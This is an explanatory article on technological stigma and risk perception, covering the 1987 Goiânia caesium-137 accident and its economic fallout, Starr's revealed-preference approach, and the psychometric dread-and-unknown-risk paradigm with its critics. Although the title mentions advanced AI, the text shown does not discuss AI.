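# Technological stigma in risk perception research, and what it predicts for advanced AI

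## What does it mean for a technology to be stigmatised?

A technology, place or product is stigmatised when people see it as dangerous and spoiled, and avoid it more than its measured harm alone would lead them to. The term comes from research on risk perception, the study of how people judge hazards, and many of the early cases involved radiation or chemicals. Among the best known is a 1987 radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia. It is an unusually clear case because most of the people and goods that others avoided had never been near the radiation.

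### The accident in Goiânia

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reconstructed the events with Brazilian experts in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). Goiânia, then a city of about a million, is the capital of Goiás, a state of cereal farms and cattle ranches. Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic moved and left behind a cancer-treatment machine with its radioactive source still inside. In September 1987, two men removed the source for its scrap value and took it home. One of them pierced the capsule with a screwdriver, and they sold the pieces to a junkyard. The junkyard's manager saw that the contents glowed blue in the dark, invited neighbours and relatives to look, and gave some away. Some people daubed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The powder was caesium chloride, a salt of radioactive caesium-137 that dissolves and spreads easily.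 Doctors blamed the first illnesses on bad food or a tropical disease. The cause came to light only on 28 and 29 September, after the manager's wife had taken the remnants by bus to the public health department.

Four people died, one of them a six-year-old girl, and 28 suffered radiation burns. Technicians checked some 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them. The main contaminated sites were junkyards and houses, and they covered about one square kilometre of a city of more than 67 square kilometres. Workers demolished seven houses and removed about 3,500 cubic metres of waste. Food was hardly affected, and soil and fruit needed countermeasures only within 50 metres of the main sites.

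John Petterson, an American researcher who flew to Brazil that November and returned the following April, documented most of what happened to everybody else. In *Goiania Incident Case Study* (1988), he dated the panic to 1 October, when a São Paulo television station ran a long and emotional broadcast about the contamination. Local newspapers had carried the story three days earlier without much effect. Hotels in other cities then refused to register guests from Goiânia, airline pilots would not fly with them, and bus drivers would not let them board. People threw stones at cars with Goiânia licence plates. A shorter article by Petterson, *The Reality of Perception* (1988), placed those attacks in São Paulo, about 900 kilometres away. Organisations including General Motors and a regional medical association cancelled conventions in Goiânia.

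Trade suffered too, though some of it recovered fast. These are Petterson's figures:

| What fell | How far | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel trade in Goiânia, normally near capacity | About 40% of rooms vacant | Six weeks; near normal by spring 1988 |
| Hotel trade at Caldas Novas, a hot-spring resort an hour's drive away | Down 30 to 40% | Back to normal by the end of the second month |
| Wholesale value of farm products from Goiás | Down by as much as 50% | Back to about 90% by January 1988, with little further gain by April |
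| Prices of clothing and other manufactures | Down about 40% | Quick recovery once sellers changed the labels |
| House prices beside the contaminated sites | A collapse, with no firm figure | Partial recovery; residents thought prices still low in spring 1988 |

Some of these numbers changed as other writers passed them on. In a much-cited summary in *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, Slovic, Layman and colleagues wrote that hotel occupancy across the region fell by 60% for six weeks. Petterson reported the 60% drop for a single large hotel, the Castros, which lost about a thousand reservations for October. Slovic, Layman and colleagues also wrote that prices of manufactured goods stayed low for 30 to 45 days, and that the source contained 28 grams of caesium chloride, while the IAEA lists 93 grams of radioactive material. The weights are probably compatible, since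 Petterson noted that the capsule held 28 grams of caesium chloride mixed with 63 grams of a binding agent.

Petterson relied heavily on interviews and wrote his interim report for Nevada's nuclear waste office, which was building a case about what a federal waste repository might do to the state's economy. The IAEA had the opposite leaning, since its statute commits it to promoting atomic energy, but it also recorded that residents of Goiânia met discrimination, even from relatives, and that sales of the surrounding state's cattle, cereals and cloth fell by a quarter in the period after the accident. We can therefore be fairly confident that the accident hurt the region's people and trade, though the exact percentages are less certain.

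A good part of the early fall in farm prices came from sellers' fear of how buyers would react, and from wholesalers exploiting that fear, rather than from shoppers refusing to buy. Wholesalers told farmers that produce from Goiás had become hard to sell, bought it at up to half off, and resold it in national markets at nearly the normal price. Towards the end of the first month the farmers found out, agreed on a minimum price, and got most of their income back. The last 10% was harder to recover. Petterson had expected the effects of the accident to be largely over by March 1988, and was surprised to find local businesses still complaining in April. They blamed rival states for keeping the story alive, but could give him no documents to prove it.

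Risk researchers call losses of this kind secondary impacts, meaning the effects of an event beyond its direct harm, such as lost sales, new regulation, lawsuits and political opposition. In Goiânia they were large compared with the accident itself. The federal government had spent about US$2.85 million on monitoring, cleanup and treatment by the end of April 1988, and published estimates of the state's costs ran to more than US$14 million. One estimate put the losses of local farmers at about US$12 million, although the caesium never reached their land.

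### From a mark on the body to a mark on a product

The ancient Greeks used the word stigma for a mark cut or burned into the body to show that its bearer was, for example, a slave or a criminal. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999) describes the practice as an early form of risk management, since the mark warned others to keep away. The word still implies a warning, but no longer a physical mark. It now refers to someone who is flawed or spoiled "in the view of some observer" (Slovic, 2009, *Talking About Recycled Water*), so stigma depends partly on the person looking.

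In his 1963 book *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman described stigma as a relation between an attribute and what other people expect. A trait discredits someone when it makes them fall short of the person others had taken them to be, and the same trait may go unremarked in different company. Goffman noticed that the discredit spreads to family and friends who do not have the trait, and that people whose mark is invisible control what others know about them so as to pass as normal. Both observations also apply well to objects. Within three weeks of the broadcast, clothing sellers in Goiás had found that their clothes would sell if they hid where the clothes came from, by replacing the labels naming their city or state with false ones.

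Slovic, Layman and colleagues argued in 1991 that the concept of stigma extends from people to environments, citing Times Beach in Missouri and Love Canal in New York, two American communities notorious for chemical contamination. "Technological Stigma", published by Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic in *American Scientist* in 1995, gave the wider idea its name. It applied the concept to technologies, places and products, and listed features that stigmatised ones tend to share. People dread the hazard and did not choose to be exposed to it. Its burden falls unfairly, for instance on children or on one town that stores a whole state's waste. The size and duration of its effects are uncertain. The event behind the stigma violates a standard of what is right or natural, and people begin to doubt the competence or honesty of whoever was in charge.

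Goiânia fits the list closely. A child died after eating with caesium on her hands, and the danger was invisible. Officials also disagreed about who was responsible for the abandoned machine. The state authorities and the federal health ministry blamed the National Nuclear Energy Commission, which blamed the state health department.

### Danger, bans and taboos

Stigma is distinct from perceived risk, a concept close to fear that refers to how risky people judge a thing to be, rather than a technical estimate of the harm to expect from it. Psychologists measure perceived risk by asking people to rate hazards on scales. It was evident in Goiânia, where more than one in ten residents queued to be checked with a Geiger counter, although the authorities had tried to discourage it. Of the first 60,000 people checked, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting, diarrhoea or similar symptoms, but none of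 those 5,000 was contaminated. In a May 1988 survey, 81.6% of respondents in the surrounding communities feared another nuclear accident, compared with only 13.7% in the city.

However, people can see a technology as very risky without stigmatising it. Many people think motorcycles and chainsaws are very dangerous and buy them anyway, and those who do not buy them rarely feel that anything has gone wrong with motorcycles. Kunreuther and Slovic explained in *The Affect Heuristic* (2001) that a stigmatised thing repels people both because it seems dangerous and because something that was good, or should have been, now seems tainted. Stigma therefore involves a change for the worse, whereas a hazard can have been there all along. Beef from Goiás, for example, had a good reputation before it was stigmatised. A technology can also lose a standing that it was only ever promised, as nuclear energy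 did in the decades after the hopeful "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s.

Avoiding a stigmatised technology is not necessarily foolish. Kunreuther and Slovic thought that a restaurant with careless hygiene deserves its stigma, and people often dispute the measured harm that the definition uses as its baseline.

A legal ban also differs from stigma, though the two often occur together. An authority makes and enforces a ban, and the same authority can lift it. After the accident, officials moved about 200 people out of 41 houses, using a fixed radiation level as their criterion, and two weeks later 30 houses were fit to live in again. By mid-December, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*, a summary of its review, the authorities had lifted the restrictions on the main contaminated areas. Nobody could lift the stigma in the same way. Schools turned away the children of exposed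 parents until state medical staff stepped in. Some school officials asked for an inspection of their buildings, were told the rooms were safe, and refused to believe it.

A product can also be stigmatised without being illegal, or illegal without being stigmatised. Rice from Goiás was stigmatised although no law forbade anyone to buy it. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in the 1920s, but millions of Americans kept drinking it with a clear conscience. When stigma and law are linked, stigma often shapes the law. The state of Rio de Janeiro quickly passed a law against burying nuclear waste within its borders, although it was among the largest users of nuclear materials in Brazil. The radiation levels that triggered evacuation in Goiás were about a tenth of the lowest values that international bodies recommended, which the IAEA attributed to political and social pressure.

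A moral taboo is harder to separate from stigma. A taboo forbids an act as wrong in itself. A hygiene certificate will not persuade someone who refuses on moral grounds to eat dog meat, and dog meat can be taboo without ever having been acceptable food. Stigma rests on a claim about danger, so proof of safety is at least relevant to it. On that assumption, more than 8,000 residents of Goiânia obtained official certificates that they, their homes or their goods were free of contamination, with mixed results. Many Brazilians took the certificates for forgeries, and some reasoned that anyone who carried one must have had cause to worry. If no evidence can shift a stigma, it has begun to work like a taboo, even if it started as a belief about danger.

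### Contained and diffuse stigma

Stigma also varies in how far it spreads. It can stay with the thing that did the harm, or with the people and places that the harm actually touched. Some of the stigma in Goiânia was limited in this way, though it was stronger than the remaining danger justified. For nearly two months, neighbours and even relatives treated people who had been through decontamination as though they were still contagious. House prices fell most steeply beside the contaminated sites.

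The refused hotel guests and the cheap rice are cases of diffuse stigma, which affects things that share a name, an industry or an image with the source of harm but not the harm itself. In Goiânia, it was strongest for Rua 57, the street where the first victims lived, and sometimes the number 57 was enough to start people talking about contamination. It was progressively weaker for the surrounding district, the city and the whole state. The district was called the Airport Sector after an airport that no longer existed, and early news reports described contamination all around "the airport", which Petterson believed put travellers off passing through Goiânia at all. He found that product losses depended on how closely buyers associated an item with the city or state, whether journalists had singled it out, and whether the place name was on the label.

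The stigma also spread to other nuclear technologies. The caesium source came from a hospital machine and had nothing to do with power stations or weapons, but Petterson observed that newspaper articles about it went on to discuss reactors, nuclear waste and the search for a national burial site, and that demonstrators opposed all of them together. He called this "cognitive lumping". Other states began to follow Rio de Janeiro's example on waste, and tribal groups from areas the government was considering for future burial sites went to the capital to protest.

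## How did researchers measure what makes a hazard frightening?

Psychologists developed a way to measure perceived risk in the 1970s, well before anyone wrote about technological stigma. They were responding partly to Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, who published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in *Science* in 1969. Starr asked, "How safe is safe enough?" Governments had to decide on nuclear power stations and other large systems, and he wanted a numerical guide to how much danger the public would accept for a given benefit.

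### Starr's answer from accident records

Starr assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of its established activities. If so, researchers can use accident records and economic statistics to work out what risks people will accept, without asking them. Preferences inferred from past behaviour in this way are called revealed preferences.

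Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person, and plotted one against the other. For the same benefit, activities people choose, such as skiing, seemed to carry about 1,000 times the risk of those they have little say in, such as electric power. He concluded that the public will accept that much more risk when it is voluntary. He also suggested that acceptable risk grows with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. Finally, he suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

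Other writers often repeated these results without Starr's caveats. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, therefore reanalyzed his data. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards and had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, risk on the best-fitting curve rose with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with the 1.8 power for voluntary risks. Two curves that differ so much in steepness eventually cross, so the gap between them depends on the level of benefit. Otway and Cohen accepted that choice and personal control matter to people, but they thought any fixed multiple drawn from these data was speculative.

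The cube law did not hold up either. Starr had based it partly on miners' wages, which were higher where accidents were more common. But most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour for that, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the danger. The benefits were also hard to estimate. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but an equally reasonable method gave about $100.

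Better data would have fixed some of this. A deeper problem is that accident statistics show how many people died, not how dangerous those people had thought the activity was. Taking part in an activity also doesn't show that a person is content with its safety. Starr had observed that more Americans travelled by car as driving became safer, and took this as a sign of what they would accept. But disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

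### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly to judge 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and handguns to skiing and food colouring. The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses, all in Oregon. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013, keeping the original list and instructions almost unchanged.

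One group of participants judged risk and another judged benefit. The risk group had to consider everyone who might die from an activity, which for electric power included the miners who dig the coal. They sorted the 30 items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. The benefit group scored benefits the same way and was told to ignore the risks. The researchers admitted to participants that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", and compared it to voting on legislation without all the facts.

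All participants then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or could be higher, and by what factor it would have to change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable risk. In 2013, for instance, the participants who judged risk gave motor vehicles an average score of 50 and wanted them about 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was about 6.3.

The 1978 answers only partly supported Starr's theory. Participants thought the risk was too high in half of their judgements and acceptable as it stood in only 40%, so society had apparently not reached a balance that they were happy with. As his theory predicted, the levels of risk they called acceptable did rise with perceived benefit, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.42 among those who had first judged risk and 0.31 among those who had first judged benefit. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that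 two sets of numbers do not rise or fall together.) In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported similar support for this link in later surveys, but also evidence that voluntariness was only one influence among several, including familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

Even the weak link with benefit was absent in 2013. Participants that year called the current risk acceptable in 66% of their judgements and too high in 26%. Many of the 30 activities had become safer by then, which may explain why people were more content with the risks. The League members were also liberal and environmentally minded, and perhaps stricter than most Americans.

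### From ratings to a map

The last part of the 1978 study had the most influence. It became the model for the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many characteristics. Researchers then analyse the ratings statistically to find out which characteristics occur together and which accompany a high perceived risk.

Fischhoff and colleagues kept the same 30 activities and chose nine characteristics of risk that earlier writers had thought important. These were whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

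The choice of characteristics matters because the analysis cannot find a feature that nobody rated. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people judge how similar hazards were without giving them a list of characteristics. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its profile on the usual characteristics is very different. Slovic and colleagues concluded from such results that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

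Each participant rated all 30 hazards from 1 to 7 on one characteristic before moving on to the next. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each hazard on each characteristic, which produced a grid of 30 rows and nine columns. These averages hide considerable disagreement among participants. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement in their judgements of overall risk was 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013.

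Researchers next compared the columns of the grid in pairs to see which characteristics were correlated. Newness and being poorly understood, for example, are correlated if hazards that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. Nine characteristics make 36 pairs, and many of the correlations were strong. In the 2013 data, the correlation between how well science understood a risk and how well the people exposed understood it was 0.85. Hazards that people had not chosen also tended to be ones they could not control.

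**Extracting factors.** Strong correlations mean that the nine scales partly repeat each other. Factor analysis replaces them with a smaller number of new scales, called factors, which preserve as much as possible of the differences between hazards. A small example with invented ratings shows how this works:

| Hazard (invented ratings, 1 to 7) | Dreaded | Uncontrollable | Catastrophic | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
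| Reactor | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Airliner | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Microwave oven | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first three columns are strongly correlated: 0.92 between dread and lack of control, 0.98 between dread and catastrophe, and 0.98 between lack of control and catastrophe. Newness has zero correlation with all three, because the reactor and the microwave oven are both new but only the reactor is dreaded. One factor can therefore summarize the first three columns, while newness needs its own. Together, the two factors retain 98% of the variation in the four columns.

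A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. Here dread and lack of control each load 0.98 on the first factor, catastrophe loads 1.00, and newness loads zero. The computer calculates the loadings, but a researcher names each factor by looking at which scales load highly on it, and might call the first one "dread".

We place each hazard on a map using its scores on the two factors, with dread along the bottom and newness up the side. To score the reactor on the first factor, we start with its dread rating of 7, which is 3 points above the column's average of 4. Dividing by the column's standard deviation of 2.55, a measure of how widely the ratings are spread, gives 1.18. The same calculation, again with an average of 4, gives 0.78 for lack of control and 1.00 for catastrophe. Averaging the three, with weights based on the loadings, gives a score of 1. The reactor also scores 1 on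 the second factor because its newness rating is one standard deviation above average. It therefore goes in the upper right corner of the map. The airliner goes in the lower right, the microwave oven in the upper left and the bicycle in the lower left.

In the 1978 data, two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine scales. Involuntariness, newness, poor understanding and lack of control all loaded heavily on the first factor, which Fischhoff and colleagues called technological risk. The second, which they called severity, was mainly the likelihood of death, with a loading of 0.91. Dread loaded about equally on both, at 0.67 on the first and 0.60 on the second, so the factors did not divide neatly into dread and the unknown.

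Later studies produced a cleaner division. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) rotated the factors in *Rating the Risks*, turning the axes of the map so that each scale lined up as closely as possible with one of them. Rotation leaves the hazards where they are relative to one another, but it changes which characteristics each axis represents. Researchers have since used the same procedure in other areas, including McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic's (1995) study of what people regard as risky for the natural environment.

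### The public's ranking and the experts'

For *Rating the Risks*, the researchers gave the 30 activities to more groups. Besides League members they asked college students, members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and 15 experts who worked on risk assessment. Slovic reprinted the rankings in *Perception of risk* (1987), the article in *Science* that made this research widely known. These are some of them, with 1 for the riskiest activity and 30 for the safest:

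| Activity | Experts | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
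| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |

The groups agreed about many hazards, and all of them ranked motor vehicles, handguns and smoking near the top. They disagreed most about nuclear power. Members of the public disagreed with the experts and also with each other, since the Active Club ranked it much lower than the other two lay groups did.

The experts seem to have treated risk as another word for annual deaths. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the activities, and the experts' risk scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those estimates. The correlation was 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for students. Fifteen experts is a small sample, but the difference is large. Swimming came tenth on the experts' list and last on the students', presumably because the experts had drownings in mind.

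The public's mistakes about death tolls explain only part of the gap. Slovic and colleagues reported that when researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, their answers were somewhat like the technical estimates but differed from their own judgements of risk. League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of all 30 activities in an ordinary year, yet they ranked it as the riskiest.

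Respondents feared an exceptionally bad year. The researchers also asked how many times more people would die if the next year were particularly disastrous. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over 25% implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. These respondents were far more pessimistic, but the official figure is an imperfect benchmark because it left out later deaths from cancer, and a review panel found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

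Disasters mattered much less for most of the other activities, so the researchers also looked at the nine characteristics. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale, while X-rays, which also involve radiation, got milder ratings. Across all 30 activities, dread and the likelihood of death were the characteristics most closely tied to lay judgements of risk. When *Rating the Risks* combined those two ratings with people's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, the result correlated at 0.95 with the risk scores given by League members and students. The experts' scores were not related to any of the nine characteristics.

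### Dread risk and unknown risk

The best-known version of the map is the one in *Perception of risk*. It covers 81 hazards, which people had rated on 18 characteristics, and most of the characteristics fell into two groups:

| Factor | A hazard scores high when people judge that |
|---|---|
| Dread risk | they cannot control it; they dread it; it could cause a global catastrophe; its consequences are fatal; its risks and benefits fall on different people; it kills many people at once; it threatens future generations; it is hard to reduce; it is increasing; exposure is involuntary |
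| Unknown risk | they cannot observe it; the people exposed do not know about it; its effects are delayed; it is new; science does not understand it |

Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste were high on both factors, and bicycles and power mowers were low on both. Handguns and commercial aviation were fairly high on dread but familiar, while microwave ovens and saccharin, an artificial sweetener, seemed poorly understood but caused little dread. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed to the hazard.

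Dread risk is the more important of the two for predicting what the public wants. According to Slovic and colleagues, the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. Experts' judgements of risk were much less closely related to a hazard's place on the map. Slovic and colleagues presumed that experts also think about annual deaths when they consider what to regulate. A regulator who shows that a technology kills few people may therefore address experts' concerns but not the public's.

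Unknown risk has a less straightforward relation to fear. In the 2013 study, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk rose with dread but fell as a hazard became more unknown. People rated handguns, smoking and fire fighting as high risks and thought they understood them well. The result may partly reflect how the factors came out that year, since people also considered the hazards that scored as unknown unlikely to kill. Still, it suggests that unfamiliarity does not frighten people much unless they also have some reason for dread. Critics have questioned how much either factor explains.

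Researchers have found the two factors in many places. In Hungary and Norway, they asked people to rate the same hazards on the same nine characteristics as Americans had. *Risk Perception in Poland* summarised the comparison and reported that the factors were similar in all three countries, though not identical. The factors also changed little when nuclear power was split into narrower hazards, such as uranium mining and the transport of waste.

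The map has also been fairly stable over time. The 30 activities came out in much the same order of risk in 2013 as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and two factors again accounted for most of the variation in the nine scales. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but ranked only tenth on unknown risk in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber warned that both samples were too small for a precise comparison, but a drop is plausible after 35 more years of reactors in operation. Despite this familiarity, participants still gave nuclear power the highest dread rating of the 30 activities and ranked it second in overall risk, behind handguns.

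## How much do dread and unfamiliarity explain?

Nearly all the evidence for the map of dread and unknown risk, including the correlation of 0.95 in *Rating the Risks*, comes from ratings averaged across a group. The results therefore describe how hazards differ in the group's average judgment, and may not hold for any individual member.

Critics usually express how much dread and unfamiliarity explain as a share of variance, which for a single predictor is the square of its correlation. A correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the variation, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25%. These shares are easy to misread because researchers report them for several different things. In the 2013 data, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that two factors captured 84% of the variation in the nine rating scales, which shows only how much the scales overlap. The same factors predicted 60% of the variation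 in perceived risk across the 30 activities, and 21% of the variation in acceptable risk.

### What averaging hides

Suppose that four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7. In this invented example, each cell gives a person's dread of the hazard first, and then their judgement of its risk:

| Hazard | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
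| Train | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Reactor | 5, 7 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each hazard's average dread rating equals its average risk rating, so the correlation between the averages is 1. But A and B both rate their dread of reactors at 5, C and D both rate theirs at 7, and each pair contains one person who rates the risk at 7 and one who rates it at 5. Among these four people, the correlation between dread and perceived risk is therefore zero for reactors, as it is in the other two rows. Every individual rating is one point above or below the average for its hazard, and these differences cancel out when we average them.

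We can also read down each column to compare one person's ratings of the three hazards. The correlation between dread and risk is then 0.50 for both A and B, and 0.94 for both C and D. So dread fully accounts for the group's view that reactors are riskier than bicycles, and for a quarter of the variation in A's risk ratings. It explains none of the difference between A's and B's risk ratings for reactors.

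Real data show a milder version of this. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the studies that had compared individuals. In one, Gardner and Gould asked people in two American states about six hazards. Ratings of deaths, catastrophic potential, dread and scientific understanding explained an average of 29% of the differences in how risky people thought a given hazard was. The share ranged from 14% for nuclear weapons in one state to 46% for handguns in the other. Two later studies, each using nine scales, found averages of 22% and 24%. Similarly, Slovic and colleagues found in their own data that dread and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 across hazards when they averaged people's ratings, but only 0.19 on average when they compared individuals' ratings of one hazard at a time.

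The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who ran the study with the 22% average, became the paradigm's most persistent critic. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he accused the psychometric researchers of the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a relationship between group averages holds for individuals. In his view, their model explains about 20% of the variance in perceived risk, not the 60% or more that the averages suggest.

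Individuals may disagree about risk partly because the word means different things to them. For *On the semantic representation of risk*, Wulff and Mata (2022) asked 1,205 Germans for five words that "risk" brought to mind, and then for five more prompted by each of those. Of these participants, 43% mentioned "danger" and 13% mentioned "money", and women and older people gave more negative associations than men and younger people. Two people who give a technology the same risk score may therefore have judged different things.

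### Comparing hazards and comparing people

Defenders of the paradigm accept the low figures but dispute what they mean. Willis and colleagues pointed out that most critics had both stopped averaging over people and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. In the invented table, this means going straight from the averages to the rows and skipping the columns.

Few researchers have analysed each participant's judgements separately. Kraus and Slovic did so in a 1988 study in which 96 participants judged 32 unnamed hazards, described only by seven characteristics and the technology they came from, such as pesticides or nuclear reactors. The characteristics explained a median of 94% of the variance in the averaged judgements and a median of 69% in individual participants' judgements, where results ranged from 27% to 98%. Participants had little else to go on, so everyday judgements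 probably follow the characteristics less closely. But when Willis and colleagues had 30 laypeople each rate 34 named ecological hazards, explanatory power again fell much less from averaged to individual judgements than the critics' figures would suggest.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) measured the effects of the two changes in analysis separately in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, a study of more traditional hazards in Santiago, Chile. Analysing individuals instead of averages lowered the share of variance explained, and comparing people instead of hazards lowered it by about as much. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), from the same side of the debate, argued that psychometric factors explain differences between people better than researchers had thought.

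Sjöberg's 20% is therefore a fair estimate of how well the ratings predict who fears a technology more than others do, but it understates how well they describe how people compare technologies. If everyone in a country dreads reactors equally, dread cannot explain why some people fear them more than others, but it may still explain why the country prefers gas. Random error also matters, since a single rating on a seven-point scale is a crude measure, and averaging removes some of that error along with the real disagreement.

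### What else people might object to

Sjöberg also thought the traditional list of characteristics left out a major one. People may object to a technology because it interferes with nature or because they consider it immoral, regardless of how many deaths they think it causes. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) tested this on nuclear waste and a Chernobyl-type reactor disaster. Tampering with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional characteristics. When he put them all into one regression, which estimates the effect of each rating while holding the others constant, the traditional characteristics lost most or all of their predictive power.

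If Sjöberg is right, some stigmas may be closer to moral taboos than to beliefs about danger. Psychometric researchers can reasonably reply that a rating of how unnatural something is can be added to their other ratings. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg himself described this addition as a considerable improvement to the psychometric model. Willis and colleagues also extended the list of ratings. They started with 39 characteristics of ecological hazards and ended up with six factors, one of which was aesthetic damage.

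Even with the new factor, most of the differences between people remain unexplained. According to Willis and colleagues, unnatural and immoral risk and the three standard factors together explained 28% of the variance in perceived risk for nuclear waste and 20% for a nuclear accident in Sjöberg's studies.

Both sides have trouble separating cause from effect, because a survey that measures perceived risk and its supposed cause at the same time cannot show which came first. Sjöberg suspected that dread is a consequence of perceived risk, so that people dread reactors because they already think them dangerous. The same could be true of his own factor, unnaturalness, since someone who has decided that nuclear waste is dangerous may be quicker to call it unnatural.

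People may also judge a technology less risky because they like what it does for them. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities that Slovic and colleagues had collected in the late 1970s. The more pleasure or economic gain people saw in an item, the lower its dread and perceived risk, even with expected deaths and several other characteristics held constant. Pleasure mattered more than economic gain, and it lowered perceived risk most for technologies. They concluded that risk ratings are "net" ratings, from which people have already subtracted some of the benefit. They also found that expected deaths strongly affected perceived risk but had almost no effect on dread, so making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce dread of it.

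Fox-Glassman and Weber, by contrast, found that perceived risk and benefit were unrelated across their 30 activities, and that adding benefit to the two factors did not improve their predictions. However, each participant judged only risk or only benefit, and the single overall measure of benefit could hide an effect of personal pleasure. Both studies relied on averages, so neither can show whether the people who enjoy a technology are the ones who think it safe.

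**Trust.** Around 1990, Slovic and others proposed that people fear a technology partly because they distrust the companies and officials in charge of it. Sjöberg agreed that trust has some effect but thought it was small, writing that most studies find it explains about 10% of the variance in perceived risk. A study by Siegrist found a much stronger relationship, which Sjöberg attributed to measuring trust and risk with similar attitude statements.

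Sjöberg thought that distrust of science itself mattered more. Two small Swedish towns had voted in referendums against further studies for a nuclear waste store. His colleague Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg then interviewed residents and found that some did not want the waste even though they did not really distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities. Sjöberg took this as a clue that people can believe an expert is honest and competent but doubt that anyone knows enough. His later surveys supported the idea.

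Sjöberg also questioned the contrast between a fearful public and objective experts, which had made trust seem important. He did not believe that the 15 risk assessors in *Rating the Risks* could have specialist knowledge of hazards as different as surgery and nuclear power. The nuclear specialists he surveyed with Drottz-Sjöberg rated the risks of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but rated the risks of radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food specialists likewise saw less risk than the public mainly in the hazards they were responsible for. This could be because specialists know their own field better, or because they are reluctant to think badly of it.

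In *Public Responses to Technological Risks*, Freudenburg and Pastor (1992) argued that conflicts over technology are often about one group imposing a risk on another. A farm family who learn that a toxic waste incinerator is coming can only accept it or protest, whereas a saver who distrusts a bank can move the money elsewhere. Sociologists would say that trust depends on what institutions do and how much power they have, and that a questionnaire comparing people within one country will capture little of this.

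The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a more radical alternative in 1982. Their cultural theory holds that people worry about dangers that threaten the kind of society they favour. It classifies ways of life by how tightly people belong to a group and how far fixed rules and roles govern what they do. Hierarchists have strong groups and strict roles. They tend to trust official experts and worry about threats to social order, such as crime. Egalitarians have strong groups without fixed ranks. They distrust powerful and secretive institutions, and so worry about nuclear power. Individualists have weak groups and few rules, and dislike restrictions on their freedom to bargain, including government regulation. Fatalists live under rules that other people make and feel they have little influence over what happens.

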